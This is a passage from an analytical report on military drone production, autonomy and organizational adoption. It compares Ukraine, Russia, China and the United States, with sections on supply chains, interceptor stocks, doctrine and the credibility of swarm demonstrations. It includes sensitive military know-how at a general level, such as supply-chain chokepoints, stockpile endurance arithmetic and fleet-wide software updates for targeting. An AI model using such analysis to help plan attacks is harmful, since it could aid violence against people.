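| Small attack drone, which a pilot steers through its camera | 10 to 20 km | Hundreds to a few thousand dollars | Millions a year in Ukraine |
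| Long-range attack drone, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed | Hundreds of kilometres or more | Tens of thousands of dollars | Hundreds of launches a day in the war in Ukraine |
| Uncrewed combat jet, which returns to base | Hundreds of kilometres or more | Millions of dollars | Hundreds planned |

A total that combines these classes hides changes in the number of expensive drones. The US Air Force plans to field 500 uncrewed jets by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). If a country had a million small drones and 500 such jets, losing every jet would lower its total by 0.05 per cent. Some Russian attack drones now also have jet engines, but they belong in the second row because they fly one way.

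Each class of drone or munition needs separate entries for five quantities. Capacity is what factories could make with enough money and parts. Orders are what a buyer has contracted for, output is what leaves the factory, and deliveries are what the army receives and accepts. Usable stock is what remains after use, faults and ageing. It excludes drones still in the warehouse if the enemy has learned to jam their radio frequency.

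Public statements often blur forecasts, current output, capacity and targets. Костенко (2026) reported in *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість* that President Volodymyr Zelensky expected Ukraine to make about 10 million drones by the end of 2026 and said it could double that. A month later, Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, gave 10 million as current annual output and the doubled figure, 20 million, as a target that required foreign support.

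### Ukraine and Russia

Vision of Humanity reports nearly five million drones in Ukraine in 2025, the most recent figure for a full year, but doesn't say who counted them. That is about 13,700 a day, while Steckler puts use at roughly 9,000 a day. The remaining drones may have gone into stock or training, or failed inspection, and the two figures may cover different types of drone.

Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in the *Ukraine Drone Brief* of 14 November that Ukraine allocated about €30 billion for 2026 to buy 9 million drones. This supports Zelensky's forecast, but it is a budget, not a count of finished drones. The average price of about €3,300 is well above that of a simple Ukrainian attack drone, so the purchase probably includes many larger ones. Ukrainian officials have a reason to give high figures for capacity, because they are asking allies to fund production that would use that capacity.

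Long-range drones are a tiny share of Ukraine's total. Zelensky said in August that Ukraine averaged 300 a day and wanted 1,000. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) calls these figures launches in its headline but production in its text. They are probably launches, because the article also cites a French analyst who counted 237 a day in April. At 300 a day, Ukraine would launch about 110,000 a year, or 1 per cent of its total expected drone output.

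Most figures for Russia come from Ukraine, which is at war with it. Ukraine's military intelligence service, HUR, told NV that Russia makes 10,000 drones a month to exhaust Ukraine's air defences (*Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*). *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026) reports that Russia's order for the year exceeds 100,000. The two figures agree, but both come from HUR, so they count as one source.

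Leaked documents described in *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) suggest a lower figure than HUR's. They include plans for a carbon-fibre plant that could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise output of Shahed-type drones by 78 per cent by 2029. If both numbers describe the same increase, the original output was about 36,000 a year, less than a third of HUR's rate. HUR may be including decoys and other cheap types, or the planners may have used an older baseline.

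Launch counts can help check production estimates. Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, counted 6,421 Russian drones in night attacks in November, about 2,800 of them jet-powered. If Russia made 10,000 drones a month, its stock would grow. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* puts that stock at about 10,000 propeller-driven drones.

The same check casts doubt on an official warning. *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* (Myronyshena, 2026) reported that forecast from Ukraine's prime minister in the middle of the month. For it to come true, daytime attacks would have had to add 3,700 jet drones to the night-time count, but reports mention only dozens. Production estimates also conflict. UNITED24 Media gives 2,000 jet drones a month in one article and 3,000 in another, *How Did Russia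 Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*. Both sides exaggerate at times, and Ukraine's warnings also support its requests for air defences.

### American targets and deliveries

The Pentagon's main programme for buying cheap drones in bulk is Drone Dominance, which tests competing designs in rounds called Gauntlets and orders from the winners. In December 2025, officials announced a target of about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or $2,900 each (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). By September, the target was more than 200,000 by 2027 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*).

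| Stage | Small attack drones |
|---|---|
| Target for 2027 | More than 200,000 |
| Planned purchase after the second Gauntlet | About 60,000 |
| Orders after the first Gauntlet | 22,320 on the official tracker, about 30,000 by Harper's account |
| Delivered by 25 August 2026 | 13,440 |
| Accepted | Fewer, because some were awaiting inspection |

The Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 winners were supposed to deliver everything within four and a half months. After more than five, they had delivered 60 per cent, and only three of the eleven companies had finished, as Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Ukraine uses 13,440 drones in a day and a half. The tracker also misses some American drones. It showed no deliveries from Perennial Autonomy, although the company had sent many other drones directly to US units.

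In October, Hegseth spoke of "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack drones this year. The orders and planned purchases above come to about 90,000. If he meant deliveries by December, they would require very large purchases elsewhere. Budget totals are also a poor guide to drone numbers, because only $16.9 billion of the Pentagon's $53.6 billion request for Drone Dominance in 2027 would buy uncrewed systems. The rest is for defences against drones, logistics, shared autonomy software and staff.

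Another Pentagon announcement needs even more care because its total combines drones with counter-drone systems. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that US forces in the Middle East received more than 24,000 items for stopping enemy drones and about 1,300 attack drones. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) carries the same release, so it does not independently confirm the numbers.

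American firms can move quickly when the order is small. According to Steckler, SpektreWorks, which may have only fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, a copy of the Shahed drone. US forces were using LUCAS in combat less than a year later. It is unclear whether the company could make tens of thousands of them.

### China's civilian factories

The PLA publishes no count of the drones it buys or owns. The best evidence of what China could make is its civilian industry, which according to Steckler holds over 80 per cent of the world commercial drone market. A factory that makes camera drones already has the motors, batteries, cameras and assembly lines to make small attack drones. The PLA would still need warheads, fuzes, radios that resist jamming, and soldiers who can fly the drones.

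Ukraine and Russia both build millions of military drones a year, largely from Chinese parts, which shows that a civilian drone industry can supply military production. Their combined output roughly indicates how many military drones China's parts makers can already support while also supplying civilian customers. In a war over Taiwan, Beijing could redirect those parts to the PLA.

This capacity would matter less in the opening days of such a war than the totals suggest. Small drones cannot fly across the Taiwan Strait, so the PLA would have to carry them over on ships or larger aircraft. Small drones would matter most after a landing, and until then China's output of long-range drones and missiles would matter more.

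### Who controls the parts

| Part | Main supplier | Effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Motor magnets | China, with 90 to 98 per cent of output by Vision of Humanity's figures | No motors, so no drones |
| Batteries | China | Output falls to what other suppliers can provide |
| Optical fibre, which links some drones to their pilots | China is the largest producer | Those drones go back to radio links that the enemy can jam |
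| Chips for flight control, sensors and communications | Several countries, with China gaining control of the market | Output falls, or makers redesign their circuits |
| Chips for onboard AI | American designers, above all Nvidia | The drones fly, but depend more on their pilots |

China's control of motors gives it a stronger position than America's control of AI chips, because drones can fly without AI chips but not without motors. Russia also gets around American controls by obtaining Nvidia chips through grey-market dealers. In 2025, Ukrainian drones struck Russia's only optical fibre factory, in Saransk, which left Russia more dependent on Chinese fibre.

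US law bars Chinese parts from the Pentagon's drones, and Roblin thinks the shortage of substitutes probably explains the late deliveries. Steckler quotes a drone manufacturer who says components for American-built drones cost "literally 100 times" more. That is probably true only of some parts, because the Pentagon plans to pay $2,900 for a whole drone, which is at most several times what a simple Ukrainian one costs. The shortage is also partly deliberate, because officials placed large orders to persuade American companies to build component factories.

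Tracking parts can reveal a drone buildup earlier than counting finished drones. If China's exports of magnets or batteries fell suddenly while its factories kept making them, it would mean that someone in China was using or storing more of them. But Beijing has tightened export controls on rare-earth minerals since 2025, so a fall could also be due to a trade dispute. Analysts should check whether exports to all countries have fallen or only exports to rivals.

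### Missiles and interceptors

HUR estimates that Russia makes 110 ballistic missiles a month and holds up to 700, or about six months' production. Defenders often fire two interceptors at each incoming missile. At that rate, stopping 110 missiles a month would take 2,640 interceptors a year. Lockheed Martin made about 600 PAC-3 MSEs, the Patriot system's most advanced interceptor, in 2025. In January 2026 it agreed to raise output to 2,000 a year over seven years, which would still not be enough. Russia does not fire every missile at a target that Patriots defend, but the gap in production explains why interceptors run short before missiles do.

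Missile counts contain errors as well. Owl Insight's November summary lists at least 159 Russian missiles launched in night attacks and at least 194 shot down, so one of these numbers must be wrong or incomplete.

The US campaign against Iran used munitions fast enough to worry Congress. Defense Daily reported that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called stocks "sufficient" for the Iran operation. That assessment does not apply to a war with China, which would require far more long-range missiles and interceptors. The Pentagon keeps the size of its stocks secret, so outsiders cannot say how much the campaign used.

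Analysts can estimate how long it would take to replace munitions that have been fired. If US forces fired, say, 1,200 PAC-3 interceptors, Lockheed Martin would need two years to replace them at 600 a year, and longer if it kept supplying other countries. Until then China would face a weaker defence, even if neither side had gained anything from AI. Analysts should record such a gap separately from shifts caused by AI, because it could change who would win a war but would close once the missiles were replaced.

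### Has China's equipment spending passed America's?

In December 2026 the Long Term Strategy Group, a consultancy in Washington, estimated that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* first reported the study. China's lead began in 2022 at about $3 billion, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China overtakes US in spending on defense procurement*. The newspaper also reports that the United States still spent much more on its military overall in 2025, an estimated $954 billion against China's $336 billion.

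*What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* (ChinaPower Project, 2015) explains that China's official budget leaves out part of the country's military spending, so the budget could not settle the question. The consultancy's founder, Jackie Deal, said it had instead estimated what the United States would pay for systems comparable to China's, according to ChinaTechNews' *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026). For example, if a warship cost China $1 billion and a comparable one would cost the Pentagon $2.5 billion, the method would count $2.5 billion.

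This is a reasonable way to compare what the two countries get for their money, since converting yuan into dollars would understate what a country with cheap shipyards can buy. But the method depends on judging which systems are comparable. If the researchers overvalued Chinese equipment by as little as 4 per cent, China's lead disappears. Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, wrote in 2022 that exaggeration is a major problem in assessing China's forces. Deal's answer explains why the study avoids exchange rates, but not how the researchers judged quality.

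A year's purchases also add to what each country already owns, and the United States has expensive equipment in service that it bought over decades. The estimate is good evidence that China is buying weapons on an American scale, but weak evidence of an AI-driven shift, because most of the money could be going into ships, aircraft and missiles that would work without AI.

### How long supplies last

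If an army uses more drones than it receives, the number of days until it runs out is its stock divided by the difference between daily use and daily output. For example, with a stock of 300,000 drones, daily use of 10,000 and daily output of 4,000, the stock shrinks by 6,000 a day and lasts 50 days.

| Daily output | Days until the stock runs out | Share of daily use that factories cover |
|---|---|---|
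| 0 | 30 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 50 | 40% |
| 7,000 | 100 | 70% |
| 9,000 | 300 | 90% |
| 10,000 | No limit | 100% |

Production matters more than stock once factories make more than half of the drones used each day, in this case more than 5,000. The closer production gets to daily use, the more each change in production affects how long the stock lasts. Raising production from 4,000 to 5,000 drones a day adds only 10 days, while raising it from 8,000 to 9,000 adds 150.

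An army receiving 4,000 new drones a day could also reach 100 days by doubling its stock. Either way it would need 300,000 more drones. Extra stock would be ready on the first day, which is better for a short war or one in which the enemy can bomb the factories. New production is better in a long war, because engineers can change the design when the enemy finds a countermeasure.

A stockpile also gives factories time to expand production. If output doubles from 4,000 to 8,000 drones a day on day 30, the army still has 120,000 drones, which last another 60 days. If the increase comes on day 51, the army has already run out. Analysts should therefore ask how quickly factories could expand as well as how much they make now.

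The model warning list includes an alarm for when production of AI-guided drones and munitions exceeds use for three months. Ukraine seems to have produced more drones than it used for that long in 2025, but that comparison covers all drones, including those without AI guidance.

### How many drones can guide themselves

Analysts can learn very little about AI from total output. They have to separate drones that can follow a target a pilot has chosen from those that can find and choose one themselves. Even simple target-following software is useful, because it lets a drone finish its attack when jamming cuts the radio link.

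Neither army publishes what share of its drones can do either. Steckler finds that many small drones now include some AI, but that the vast majority are far from autonomous and all still need at least one human pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and it would probably not have trained so many if most of its drones could attack without a pilot.

There are exceptions, mostly among larger drones. Vision of Humanity reports that Russia's V2U identifies targets without an operator. In the 5 December issue, Kryzhanivska describes a 2 December attack on Kyiv by drones with autonomous guidance, and notes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets on their own. This conflicts with Steckler's statement about pilots, unless someone still launches and supervises each drone.

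Based on this evidence, a rough guess is that 5 to 30 per cent of new small drones in Ukraine can follow a chosen target, and fewer than 1 per cent can find and attack one on their own. The share is probably higher among long-range drones. Examining wreckage could narrow the range. If 30 of 200 recovered drones carried a suitable camera and processor, the estimate would be 15 per cent, give or take about 5 percentage points. However, drones that hit their targets leave less to recover, so the sample would contain too many failures. A suitable processor also shows only that a drone could run tracking software.

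### What a software update could change

The processors matter because new software can make an existing drone much better. Engineers train a model on recent combat video, shrink it to fit the drone's chip, test it and send the file to the units. Technicians then copy it onto each drone.

Suppose an army has 300,000 drones, and 60,000 of them carry a suitable processor that so far does little. If 15 per cent of all its drones reach their targets, that is 45,000 drones. If an update raised the rate to 75 per cent for the 60,000, in line with the CSIS estimate for AI-assisted navigation, the total would rise to 81,000, an 80 per cent increase without any new drones. The same update would raise the total to 225,000 if every drone had the processor, and would change nothing if none did.

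A military could also update its drones almost overnight. If each update takes ten minutes, 1,000 technicians could update 60,000 drones in ten hours, and the usual counts of drone output and stock would not change.

The gain in destroyed targets would be smaller because, according to Steckler, the precision of AI-assisted strikes remains low. It would also be smaller for fibre-optic drones, because jamming does not affect them. An enemy can reverse the gain with new decoys or camouflage, perhaps within weeks.

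Analysts can still prepare for such a change by counting processors before the software arrives. Large orders for onboard AI chips, or identical empty sockets in recovered drones, would show that an army was leaving room for an upgrade. Data collection is another possible sign. Russia has recently sent dozens of jet drones over Ukraine by day, when they are less effective, and some analysts think it is training and calibrating autonomous systems. The flights could equally be meant to tire the defenders, so the better test is whether later drones find their targets more often when their links fail.

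## Judging doctrine and reorganization

Analysts can tell from empty processor sockets that an army plans better software for its drones, but not whether its officers would fight differently once they had it. New weapons have often changed wars only after armed forces built units around them, retrained people and decided who could use them without asking permission. Reorganization may therefore be a good indicator of a coming shift, if analysts can distinguish it from the renaming of existing units.

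### Money, organization and the aircraft carrier

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, which he applies to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), explains the spread of military innovations by how much money and organizational change they require. Financial costs are higher if the armed forces can't buy the technology commercially. Organizational change is hardest when an innovation disrupts what a force sees as its main task or threatens the status of its elite, such as an air force's fighter pilots.

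Horowitz's book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) applies the theory to several cases. Nuclear weapons were expensive but required little reorganization, so money was the main barrier. Carrier warfare required both money and reorganization, and most navies chose to counter carriers with submarines and missiles instead. Suicide bombing is cheap, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA would have had to change too much to adopt it. Small drones are also cheap but disruptive to adopt. Slusher (2025) argues that they have opened air power to countries that could never afford a conventional air force. On Horowitz's theory, then, the richest air forces have no special advantage in adopting them.

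Britain put the first true aircraft carrier into service in 1918 and had the world's best battleship fleet. The Royal Navy at first expected carriers to provide spotter planes for the battleships, and the Royal Air Force controlled the aircraft on board until the late 1930s. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields that could attack on their own. In 1926 the US Congress reserved command of carriers for officers trained in aviation, which gave ambitious officers a reason to learn to fly. By the time American carriers won the Battle of Midway in 1942, helped by codebreaking and luck, Britain's early lead in the technology had long since stopped mattering.

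CSET divides such a revolution in military affairs into four parts, which work as a checklist:

1. Technological change: can the technology do something important that was impossible before?
2. Military systems evolution: have armed forces built it into weapons or command systems?
3. Operational innovation: do they fight in a new way?
4. Organizational adaptation: have they changed their units and command to suit that way of fighting?

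The Royal Navy was early on the first two parts and late on the others. CSET found the same pattern with AI in the United States and China, and concluded that AI had not led either country to change its military organization. That conclusion is several years old, and Maven's use in Iran shows that the second part has advanced. But Steckler concluded in August 2026 that AI had not changed how the United States fights.

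The last two parts may take decades. *Engines of Power* (2021) compares AI to electricity and predicts that its largest military effects will come only after a long period of development. It also argues that armed forces will depend more on ties to a broad base of AI engineers than on a few star researchers. An analyst could therefore count engineering posts in ordinary units as well as at headquarters.

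### Which signs are costly

A sign of change is informative if an army that did not intend to change would be unlikely to show it. The strengths assigned to the signs below are rough judgments.

| Sign | Cost to an army that does not mean it | Strength as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Almost none | Very weak |
| Published doctrine | Staff time | Weak, but useful for learning what leaders want |
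| New unit or branch | Little if it takes over existing staff, much if other units shrink | Weak until its people and tasks are known |
| Changed career paths | Officers from the old elite lose promotions | Strong |
| Training hours | Soldiers practise other skills less | Fairly strong, if the records are honest |
| Delegated authority | Senior commanders lose control but still answer for mistakes | Strong, but hard to observe |

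Public information about course length can help analysts judge how well a military trains its drone pilots. In 2025 the US Army launched a three-week course on small attack drones that runs six times a year, and the Marine Corps' drone courses last from two to fifteen days. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Analysts should not treat graduates of the American courses as equivalent to Ukrainian pilots until the courses grow much longer or the drones require much less skill.

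### China's "intelligentized" army

Chinese doctrine calls the use of AI in war "intelligentized" warfare. This concept follows "informationized" warfare, which centres on networks and control of information. According to Lokmat Times' *PLA undergoes major restructure as it emphasises information capabilities for war*, China's 2019 defence white paper describes a shift from informationized to intelligentized warfare through technologies such as AI, cloud computing and quantum information. Some Chinese strategists want to use AI to influence how an enemy perceives events and makes decisions.

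On 30 July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should make more military use of uncrewed intelligent technology and "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). He also called for rigorous testing under combat conditions. The instruction confirms that AI is a priority for China's top leadership, but it calls for gradual change. Xinhua's report gives no deadline for the intelligent system, although it repeats the PLA's separate goals for 2027.

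The PLA's largest recent reorganization came in April 2024. China abolished the Strategic Support Force, which it had created in 2015 to combine space, cyber and information units, and set up an Information Support Force to run and defend military networks. Wuthnow (2025) describes the aims as information dominance and better joint operations. The new force and separate space, cyber and logistics forces all report directly to the Central Military Commission, through which Xi commands the armed forces.

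Better networks would help the PLA use AI, but there are several other explanations for the reorganization. The Strategist's *New Chinese reform addresses overlaps, reflects challenge of military control* (2024) points to duplicated responsibilities and corruption. In *China's New Info Warriors* (2024), Wuthnow thinks Xi had to undo part of an earlier reform, whereas Jamestown Foundation's *Planned Obsolescence* argues that the old force was probably meant to be temporary. It also judges that the force's successors probably kept its units, capabilities and missions. If so, the reorganization changed reporting lines more than how the units fight. An observer quoted by Lokmat Times thought the PLA had hidden its plans well, so outsiders had little notice.

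### How ready the PLA is

*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study for the think tank CSIS, examines whether the PLA could use its new equipment effectively in a war. It draws partly on interviews with military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt with the PLA directly.

The researchers expect the PLA's main problems to be in command. Military commanders share authority with political commissars, which could slow decisions or cause disputes in combat. Purges have removed many experienced commanders, and their replacements may have been chosen for loyalty. The PLA has created standing joint commands, but its services would probably still struggle to fight together. They could also find it hard to identify and strike targets they hadn't planned for.

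Training may not expose these problems. *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026) relays the study's findings that exercises are often scripted or too easy, that some training is falsified, and that Chinese studies themselves dismiss heavily scripted pilot training as "nanny-style". One mistake can end a career, so officers have little reason to experiment. Scripting and falsification also make reported training hours weaker evidence for China than for a country whose records outsiders can audit.

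The study looks for weaknesses to balance work that focuses on the PLA's strengths, and it says that almost every part of the PLA has improved. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) notes that the Pentagon also sees continued progress towards the 2027 goals despite the purges. The US Army's training command (T2COM) argues in *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026) that the PLA is rapidly improving through realistic training against dedicated opposing forces. Both accounts could be true of different units. An analyst could look for exercises that the visiting unit loses and check whether its commander keeps the job.

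ASPI's *The People's Liberation Army* (2026) suggests that China may be producing hardware faster than it can improve leadership, training and doctrine. It adds that Xi sees more political education as the solution. That might make officers more obedient without making them better at using new weapons.

Delegated authority is the hardest indicator to judge in China. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles in the PLA's official newspaper. Articles insisting that human commanders have the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while AI articles rose from 967 to 2,513, an increase from about 47 to 61 per thousand AI articles. This shows the PLA's public commitment to human command but not how far down it delegates authority, since the commander who decides could equally be a general in Beijing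 or a captain in the field.

By January 2026 the Central Military Commission had only two members left, Xi and a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops. Lim argues that Xi distrusts human commanders and hopes that AI will compensate for them. If it does, the PLA could make decisions faster without delegating authority, and an analyst who watched only for delegation would miss the change. Faster strikes on moving targets in unscripted exercises would be a better indicator, because they would show progress whether a junior officer or a distant headquarters gave the order.

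### The American strategy and the eight bottlenecks

The US strategy is more explicit. Three memoranda of 9 January 2026 lay out a plan to create an "AI-first" force through seven "Pace-Setting Projects", wider access to data and more compute, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In its strategy (2026), the Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon) also promises to remove bureaucratic barriers and reward officials who rethink old approaches around AI.

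Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that the Pentagon's AI office had 30 days to define measures of how fast each project deploys AI, and then had to report at least monthly. Regular reports make it harder for officials to forget the strategy. However, deployment speed measures when software arrives, which belongs to the second part of CSET's checklist. A unit could install every update on time without changing how it fights.

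Steckler's eight bottlenecks show how much else has to change. Most of the examples concern drones.

| Bottleneck | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | Drones that navigate by camera struggle in poor visibility |
| Cultural inertia | In 2016 the general who ran the Army's aviation centre feared that more drones would take away from crewed aircraft |
| Bureaucratic processes | One office bought the Switchblade attack drone and another bought its munition |
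| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk to pay for a newer drone |
| Industrial challenges | Builders of uncrewed ships compete with data centres for the same engines |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout helicopter drone flew within about a year of its contract, then took six more years to be cleared for operations |
| Integration | The Replicator initiative delivered drones without new doctrine or guidance for units |
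| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan reported waiting up to an hour for permission to fire |

Removing one obstacle to adopting military AI can make another worse. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent, which may get weapons to units sooner. But soldiers have to trust the weapons they receive. During the fighting against the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Less testing would make such delays more likely.

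The US Army's experience with the Shadow drone shows the risk of trusting reorganization too readily. In Iraq in 2006, an experimental task force paired drones with Apache helicopters, and its commander said mission success rose from 80 to as much as 95 per cent. From 2014 the Army put Shadows and Apaches under one command. It treated the drones as assistants to the helicopters, although the Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that an Apache could handle. Units began leaving their Shadows at home when they went to war. The Army kept this arrangement until 2025, by which time it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

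This programme had a new structure, years of training and official praise. Steckler's own squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the programme. The resources put into a reorganization are therefore good evidence that leaders are serious, but much weaker evidence that their idea works.

### Separate drone forces in Ukraine and Russia

In 2024 Ukraine went beyond adding drones to existing units and created the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of its armed forces with its own commander. That year Russia set up Rubicon, a centre that trains and fields elite drone teams. In November 2025 Russia confirmed that it had formed its own drone branch.

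Ukraine created its drone branch after combat had already changed. Its soldiers were using small attack drones on a large scale in 2023, after overcoming early resistance from senior commanders, so an analyst who waited for the new branch would have recognized the change about a year late. In 2025 the branch's commander, Robert Brovdi, said that it made up about 2 per cent of Ukraine's forces but accounted for roughly a third of the targets they destroyed. The branch had absorbed some of the best existing drone units, including Brovdi's own, so the figure reflects the quality of those pilots more than the benefit of reorganizing them.

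A separate drone branch can still speed up the later adoption of AI-native systems. Ukraine has more than thirty drone training centres and has cut the time to test and approve an uncrewed system from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Most of its drones depend on human pilots, so its drone units are not yet organized around AI-native systems. But if better autonomy software arrived, they would already have the technicians, supply lines and tactics to use it. The PLA is also developing drones based on what it has seen in Ukraine and the Middle East, but according to ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), institutional inertia may slow its learning and give Taiwan a chance to learn faster.

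### Slowest step or new name?

One reading of this evidence is that reorganization is the slowest step, so its completion is the best sign that a shift is near. The carriers support this reading, as does Iran, where faster target processing did not bring success. Another reading is that armed forces often rename and rearrange units without changing how they fight. The end of the Strategic Support Force may be an example, and the Shadow programme shows that even expensive changes can achieve nothing.

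The announcement of a new branch fits the renaming reading best, because it is cheap and governments have many reasons to make one. Changes in who gets promoted, what soldiers practise and who can order a strike are much better signs of a real shift. They may still come years too early, as the 1926 carrier law did, or after combat has already changed, as in Ukraine. Five observations would help to separate the two readings:

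- Older units lose people, money or tasks to the new one. If nobody loses anything, the army has probably added a label or an experiment.
- Officers who specialize in drones or software begin to command mixed forces, instead of staying in technical posts.
- The new unit has a different task from its predecessor. The same bases, staff and mission would point to renaming.
- Within two years, commanders rewrite the unit's procedures in response to failures. An army that reports only success is probably not learning.
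- Units take the new systems on real deployments when they are free to leave them behind.

The alarm in the model warning list goes off when a full brigade, air wing or flotilla has trained with AI-native systems for a year. The Shadow units could have passed a similar test for drones, so the alarm should also require the first and last of these observations. Nothing in the Chinese or American record described here meets that standard. Reorganization would also take time to spread, so an analyst who finds one such brigade should next estimate how quickly the army could form ten more.

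## Judging tests, exercises and combat use

AI-native systems that a brigade has trained with for a year can still fail against an enemy who jams, hides and shoots back, so analysts also need evidence of how well the systems perform. Governments and manufacturers publish plenty of it, from parade footage to combat video, but they usually choose the occasion and what to show.

### A ladder of evidence

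The ladder below ranks evidence mainly by how much opportunity the system had to fail. In an instrumented test, engineers record the position, signals and result of each flight. A free opponent is an opposing force that chooses its own moves and can win.

| Evidence | What it proves | What could fake it | Details to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parade | Someone built the object or a model of it | Empty shells | Engines, sensors, later photographs in flight |
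| Scripted demonstration | The system can work once in conditions its makers chose | Hidden operators, rehearsed targets, edited film | Operators per drone, uncut video, who placed the targets |
| Instrumented test | How well it does one measured task | Easy targets, uncounted failures | Number of trials, definition of success, weather |
| Exercise against a free opponent | It can cope with people trying to beat it | Rules that tie the opponent's hands | Unscripted targets, losses on both sides |
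| The same under jamming | It can work without clear radio links or satellite navigation | Weak jammers, frequencies known in advance | Strength of the jamming, what drones did after losing contact |
| Repeated use by ordinary units | Soldiers can run it without its developers | Company engineers working in the unit, hand-picked crews | Training hours, spare parts, share of drones fit to fly |
| Combat | It works against this enemy for now | A weak enemy, footage of hits only | Attempts as well as hits, results over several months |

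One detail can change what a test proves. In September 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported that a Swedish drone had chosen its own target but relied on a map drawn by a person. If the map confined the drone to a field with one vehicle in it, the test showed little about the drone's ability to choose between targets.

### China's parade and swarms

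At China's parade in September 2025, trucks carried the uncrewed combat aircraft, as images in The Aviationist's *China’s New UCAVs Come into Full View at Parade* (2025) show. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Chinese Parade Emphasizes Operational Fifth-Gen Fighters, Unmanned Aircraft* quotes an analyst who counts five Chinese designs for drones that would accompany crewed fighters. Four appeared at the parade. The fifth may have been unfinished, or China may have preferred to hide it.

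The defence news site Army Recognition could not tell which aircraft in China's parade were in service and which were prototypes or mock-ups. It also noted that the GJ-11, a stealthy combat drone, had once appeared to be only a concept but became a real aircraft. The parade was therefore reasonable evidence of what China wants to build but poor evidence of when it will be ready.

On 20 January 2026, Chinese state television showed a swarm test by the PLA's National University of Defence Technology. According to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch*, the broadcast said that one soldier could control more than 200 drones while software divided tasks and switched drones between reconnaissance, diversion and strike. Particle.news' *China Publicizes 200-Drone AI Swarm Controlled by One Soldier* adds that each launch vehicle holds 48 drones and that the developers reported testing the swarm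 under electromagnetic interference. Nobody outside China has verified these claims.

A swarm with one operator can still need other people to run it. More than 200 drones need at least five of these vehicles. If each had a crew of three, 16 people would be involved, including the operator, or about one for every 13 drones. The ratio also depends on how often the drones need help. If each drone needed ten seconds of attention every ten minutes, one operator could manage at most 60. Accounts of the broadcast omit how often the operator intervened, how many drones failed, what the weather was like and whether anyone moved the targets. Until these details are available, the test counts as a scripted demonstration, even if the interference was real.

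*China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) reports a similar claim by engineers from the state-owned electronics company CETC, who said on state television that one person could control 96 drones, which could finish their mission with "zero signal". Hosford finds this somewhat more credible because civilian Chinese companies make similar claims. But companies that hope to sell to the PLA have the same reason to exaggerate as CETC, so their claims add little. Two vehicles carrying 48 drones each would also make 96, so both broadcasts may have been about the same family of equipment.

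A naval drill that state television showed on 4 January comes closer to an exercise against an opponent free to choose its own actions. One side sent several waves of low-flying attack drones, and the other defended with ship-based missiles and other interceptors. An analyst would want to know whether the attackers could choose their own route and timing, and how many drones got through. The drill tested the ship's defences more than the drones' software. Ruzic also describes a March 2026 exercise off Zhuhai in which a swarm of uncrewed L30 boats patrolled and intercepted other vessels together. These tasks were more useful than flying in formation, but a cooperative boat is much easier to intercept than one that tries to escape.

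### American swarms and uncrewed fighters

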